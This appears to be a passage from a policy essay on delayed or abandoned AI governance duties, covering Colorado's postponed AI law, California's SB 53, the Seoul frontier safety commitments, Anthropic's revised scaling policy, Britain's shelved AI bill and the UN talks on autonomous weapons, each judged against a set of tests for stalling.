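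The Chamber's complaint is fair, since a company cannot design its notices around rules that do not exist yet. Staggered dates would address this problem better than a blanket delay. The law already specifies that people must get a notice and an explanation, so companies can do most of the preparation without the rules. In May, Consumer Finance Monitor advised them to start listing the systems they use.

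The start date of 1 January 2027 looks firmer than the earlier ones. It falls before the 2027 legislative session, so lawmakers would need another special session to move it in time. In *A view from DC*, published on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to start on that date.

### California's veto and its second attempt

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a very expensive model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and required outside audits and a way to shut such models down. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn of dangers.

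California never accepted the duties in SB 1047, so the veto was opposition, and voters could see who was responsible. Colorado's governor signed a broad law that never took effect. By December 2026, a weaker California law had been in force for eleven months, while the people Colorado's 2024 law was meant to protect had not yet received any notices.

The comparison makes California look somewhat better than it should. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very large companies, some of which had already published safety frameworks, while Colorado's law would have covered thousands of employers, lenders and landlords. California also gave up a great deal by passing a narrower law, since a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it can still release a dangerous model.

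### What the other states are waiting for

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, with longer intervals before some duties begin.

| Law | Signed | Start date | What the interval is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Finishing frameworks and setting up incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Setting up a registration system for developers |
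| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Finding auditors and producing a year of records for them to check |

Under New York's law, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration. Companies needed little of the year's delay to prepare, because California already required frameworks from the largest developers. The case for the delay therefore depends on what the state had to set up.

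Illinois has a better reason to delay its audits. Morrison Foerster described SB 315 in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor cannot check whether a company followed its framework until the company has had one for a while. Qualified auditors are also scarce, though a year's delay will help with that only if someone trains more. Developers must still meet the law's other duties, which provide some protection until the audits begin.

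All three states set these intervals when they passed their laws, and each interval gives companies or officials time to prepare for a known duty. Colorado's first interval was also supposed to give lawmakers time to rewrite that duty. A company that began an impact assessment in 2024 was preparing for a requirement that the governor already wanted to change and that no longer exists.

### Should states wait for Congress?

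Almost everyone in Colorado's dispute agreed that a national law would be better. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of California and Colorado shows why. Both states' rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. California's rules, which fall under its privacy law, cover a hiring tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's also cover tools that assist a recruiter. California often requires companies to let people opt out or appeal, and Colorado requires them to explain rejections. A company hiring in both states may need two sets of notices for the same software.

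That is a burden, and fifty versions would be a greater one. But it does not prevent companies from complying, and it justifies waiting only if Congress is likely to act. Weiser said in 2019 that a federal privacy law would be the best solution. Colorado passed its own privacy law, and in 2025 he was still criticizing Congress for failing to act.

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025 would have ended the patchwork at once but put no federal safety rules in its place. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it (Colorado Attorney General, 2025), and the Senate removed it that July. In a later letter to congressional leaders, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser said he would accept a federal law that overrode the states if it protected people and let attorneys general enforce it, but not a ban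 on state laws with nothing to replace them.

The Trump administration then pressured states without waiting for Congress. In his letter, Weiser criticized a draft executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from Colorado because of its AI law. The administration also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and the department joined xAI's case. This pressure made the 2024 law riskier to defend, and the replacement law dropped many of the provisions under attack. It is unclear how much the pressure shaped the replacement, since Colorado's leaders had wanted changes long before.

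By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, as Transformer reported that month. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
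| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |

The proposals weaken the argument for waiting. None would override stronger state laws, so even if one passed, companies would still face different rules in different states. The proposals also concern the most advanced models, so they would do little for a Coloradan who is turned down for a job because of a simple scoring tool.

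Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, more than three years after the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators to work inside companies, but a duty to keep records of serious incidents needs no such preparation and could start much sooner.

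States can also reduce the patchwork of AI laws without waiting. They can copy each other's definitions, as Colorado and Connecticut tried to do in 2024, or pass laws that lapse when Congress adopts protections at least as strong.

### The seven tests, before and after

The answers below use only what people could know when each argument was made.

| Question | Colorado's delay, August 2025 | The moratorium, May 2025 |
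|---|---|---|
| Had anyone accepted the duty? | Yes, Colorado had in 2024 | States with AI laws had, but Congress had not |
| Was there a specific constraint that time could remove? | Only for disputed parts of the law that needed redesign | No, differing state laws were costly but did not prevent compliance |
| Did someone have the job and the money to remove it? | Partly, since lawmakers planned new talks but had already failed twice | No, the moratorium did not oblige Congress to write national rules |
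| Was there an end date? | Yes, 30 June 2026 | Yes, after ten years |
| What protected people in the meantime? | Existing discrimination law, but no AI notices | Mainly laws not specific to AI |
| Did the duty keep its substance? | Yes on paper, though the purpose of the delay was to change it | No, states could not have enforced their AI laws |
| What would happen on the new date? | Nobody could know | Nobody could know |

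On this evidence, Colorado could defend a short delay for impact assessments, at least if it treated them as a faulty requirement and worked on a better one. Postponing the notices was stalling, because nothing required the delay. The moratorium is harder to defend, although many of its supporters opposed state regulation altogether and so were not postponing a duty of their own.

Colorado's lawmakers used the extra months to reach the agreement they had failed to reach in August. But the law did not take effect on 30 June, and by then they had removed most of its preventive duties. The notice requirements stayed much the same. If those had taken effect in February 2026, companies would have had to change little to comply with the new law, and people in Colorado would have had eleven more months of being told when software was helping to judge them.

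Congress had still passed none of the three proposals nineteen months after the House approved the moratorium. If the Senate had also approved the moratorium, California could not now be enforcing SB 53, and New York and Illinois would have had to wait until 2035 to enforce their laws.

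## What became of AI safety promises that were never made law?

Colorado's legislature had to vote publicly to replace its AI law, but a company can rewrite a voluntary promise whenever its board agrees, and a government can leave a promised bill out of its next programme. Courts can seldom enforce either kind of promise. Both are still accepted obligations, because companies and ministers made them in public and took credit for them.

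### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publishing a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

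Each company's framework had to set thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. If the company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

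Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve at the end of that year.

| | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
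| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Had published nothing by the end of 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had a framework within about a month of the deadline. Anthropic needed little effort because it had published its first framework in 2023. xAI had only a draft by the summit and did not finish it until August 2025.

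Mistral and Z.ai had still published nothing by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Ten companies had published in less than a year, so no obstacle common to the industry can explain the delay. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company without such a model could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument might be fair from Samsung, but it is harder to accept from Z.ai, whose chief executive has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

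Some companies that published a framework also fell short. A week after the summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows cost as an excuse, much as Colorado's new law does for human appeals. The Seoul text also required checkable thresholds, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the published thresholds rarely contained numbers.

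Neither government reports on the official page which signatories kept the promise, so outsiders have had to work it out themselves. Britain has updated its page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only once, to add new signatories three days before the Paris summit.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy was an if-then rule. Each level of dangerous capability required certain safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if they weren't ready before a model reached that level. The company described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

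The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that its newest model would help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on stronger safeguards. These included software that blocks dangerous answers even when users try to trick the model. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, believes the company would not have built such strong defences without the policy (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

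The next levels were much harder to meet. People generally understood them to require protecting the company's models from thieves backed by a foreign state. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause or something close to one.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

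| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training or deploying without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would pause | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report of this kind | Every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
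| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels | A public list of specific goals, which are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic's main reason was a version of the argument about rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company admitted that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

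Karnofsky's second reason was that staff knew the company might have to stop work if they declared a model dangerous enough to reach the next level. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the line, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A strict promise can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less honest. He also argued that people work harder towards goals they can reach, and compared the old policy to running a race to beat the world record rather than your personal best.

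Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt the company. A report that admits to a high risk and then defends the release will attract less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before each release of a very capable model. On balance, they still prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not have kept. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was harsher and thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

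Anthropic may be right that it could not have protected its models against foreign states in two years. But the old promise already covered that possibility, since the company could keep it by either building the safeguards or stopping. Anthropic objected to stopping because it would hurt the company and, in Anthropic's view, safety. Those harms can be a good reason to change a promise, but they did not make this one impossible to keep.

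Anthropic openly withdrew the duty rather than postponing it, and explained why, so critics could attack the decision. In this respect the new policy resembles Colorado's replacement law more than the state's earlier delays.

The company revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Its list of versions includes marked-up copies of the spring revisions. These copies make it harder to shrink a promise in small steps, but there is none for version 3.0, where one would have been most useful.

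### Google's earlier change

A year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google made its own promise depend on what its rivals did. In the week before the Paris summit, it published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in which it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

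Google therefore added this condition in the framework it published as the Seoul deadline arrived. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has since effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. OpenAI has also left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.

Anthropic gave up the more prominent promise, but outsiders can hold it to more of its remaining commitments. It must explain in each risk report why it went ahead, and Williams and Freund know of no other leading developer that does this in a structured way. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

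### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Anthropic's first policy let the company relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cases where a rival had reached, or would soon reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

For about thirteen months, the promise was close to unconditional. For the next sixteen months, it depended on what rivals did, but this condition was in a footnote that many people missed. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

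Even so, besides stating the old condition openly, version 3.0 changed what happens when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Suppose a developer can find out how careful its rivals are only 40 per cent of the time, and that in half of those cases they are careless.

| What the developer knows | How often | Strict safeguards under the old condition | Strict safeguards under the new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
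| Rivals are careful | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals are careless | 20% | No | No |
| Unclear | 60% | Yes | No |

In this invented example, the developer keeps strict safeguards 80 per cent of the time under the old condition and only 20 per cent under the new one. The example leaves out Anthropic's additional promise to delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a very capable model. But the unclear case matters in practice, because Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

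The Seoul promise did not depend on rivals, but a company could revise any part of its approach, including the part about not deploying a dangerous model, if it published its reasons. Anthropic published its reasons, so it probably complied with the Seoul text even though it dropped the promise to pause.

Companies have since made promises that are conditional from the start. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would act only if several well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has said what should trigger a pause or who should decide when it ends.

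These developers are like two parties that would each vote to pay for auditors only if the other did. A conditional offer is worth something if the company making it works to meet the condition, by drafting terms or paying for ways to verify them. Without such work, each company can delay indefinitely by citing the others' inaction.

### Does punishing revisions discourage promises?

Karnofsky was frustrated that many people saw any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy if he had expected this reaction. If he is right, critics who punish companies for backing out of promises will get weaker promises next time.

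Suppose a promise earns a company goodwill worth 10, and there is a 50 per cent chance that keeping it will later cost 30. If the company would lose only 5 in reputation by breaking it, it will make the promise and break it if keeping it becomes expensive. If it would lose 40, it would keep the promise, but the average cost of 15 exceeds the goodwill, so it never makes the promise. In this example, harsh criticism of broken promises deters the company only from making a promise it would have broken once keeping it became expensive.

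If the chance of having to pay is only 20 per cent, keeping the promise costs 6 on average, so the company still makes the promise under the harsh penalty, and keeps it. In this simple model, punishment mainly deters companies from making promises they don't expect to be able to afford.

The model leaves out the good a promise can do before anyone breaks it. Anthropic built its defences against weapons misuse partly because of a policy whose most demanding part it later dropped. A company may also find that keeping a promise it made in good faith would do harm, as with the faulty hiring test in an earlier example. It should then be able to change the promise without disgrace.

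How a company revises a promise therefore matters, as well as the fact that it did. Anthropic changed its policy before the hardest duties applied, published its reasons and offered something in exchange. But it had also benefited from a reputation for strictness for more than two years, and people who relied on that may reasonably trust its next promise less. A company that wants to remain free to revise a promise could give it an expiry date, so that nobody assumes it is permanent.

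### Britain's missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). After Labour won, the new government set out its plans that July in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament. It used softer wording, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*).

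| Date | What happened | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The government held back a short bill that would have made developers submit models to its AI Security Institute for testing | Ministers reportedly wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies |
| June 2025 | Ministers planned a broader bill instead, to come no earlier than the next King's Speech | They wanted one law to cover several issues, including safety and copyright |
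| May 2026 | The King's Speech contained no AI bill | The government put AI measures into laws for particular sectors |

Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* describes both the original plan for a short bill and the broader plan that replaced it. The government could have passed the short bill first, because it already had an institute to test models for danger, and those tests did not depend on settling the dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted books. Instead, it replaced a small reform that was nearly ready with a large one that was not, a move Cornford would have recognised.

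Waiting for Washington was also a weak reason for delay, because the wait had no end date and nobody in Britain controlled how long it would last. If ministers thought testing would drive companies away, that was an argument against the duty itself, and they could have made it openly.

The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban creating sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament passed that ban in 2025. The government could therefore legislate on AI when it wanted to. The comparison is imperfect, because few people lobby for deepfakes and a ban on them needs no technical tests.

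DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the government's planned Regulating for Growth Bill would let companies test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. That may be useful, but it would put no duty on the developers of the most powerful models. Policy Connect, a think tank, heard "murmurs" in May that an AI bill would still arrive in 2026.

On this record, the government was stalling. Nothing required it to hold back the short bill, and it neither kept its promise nor openly withdrew it. Ministers may now believe that rules for each sector work better. If so, they should say that the manifesto promise no longer stands, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.

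### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have met at the UN in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. These meetings work by consensus, so a few states can block what nearly all the others want. "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. According to the report, experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to the same report.

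Most of this is opposition rather than stalling, because states that reject a binding treaty never accepted a duty to sign one. States that want a treaty face a real obstacle because they need the votes of others, but they could negotiate outside the consensus talks, as governments did for the 1997 ban on landmines. Many states later joined that ban, although the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it, and those most likely to use such weapons might not join.

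The decision is progress because the experts now have to draft the rules. A 2023 mandate had asked them only to report the elements of a possible agreement to the 2026 conference. A state that agreed to the drafting and then obstructs it could now be accused of stalling, though only over the drafting.

### The seven tests applied to promises

| Question | Missing Seoul frameworks | Anthropic's promise to pause | Britain's AI bill | UN weapons rules |
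|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone accepted the duty? | Yes, the companies signed | Yes, with an exception for careless rivals | Yes, in a manifesto and a King's Speech | Only a duty to draft rules |
| Was there a specific constraint that time could remove? | None that stopped the other companies | Yes for security against states, no for pausing | No | Yes for states that want a treaty, no for those blocking it |
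| Did someone have the job and the money to remove it? | The companies have not shown this | Partly, through public safety goals | The testing institute existed, but ministers held back the bill | Experts have the job of drafting |
| Was there an end date? | Yes, February 2025, and it has passed | No, Anthropic withdrew the promise | No | Yes for the draft, no for any duty |
| What protected people in the meantime? | Other laws, such as EU and Chinese AI rules | Existing safeguards, risk reports and state laws | Laws not written for the most powerful models | The existing laws of war |
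| Did the duty keep its substance? | There is no framework to compare | No | No, the bill grew broader and then vanished from the programme | Still open, because the rules may not bind |
| What happened when the date came? | Nothing | There is no date | There is no date | Nobody can know until the drafting period ends |

The tests are designed for delays, so counting the bad answers in each column would be misleading. Anthropic has no end date because it no longer says it will pause, while Britain has none because its government never said when it would act. Outsiders can already judge Anthropic's decision by the reasons it published. The British government has made no such decision, and ministers can still say the bill is coming.
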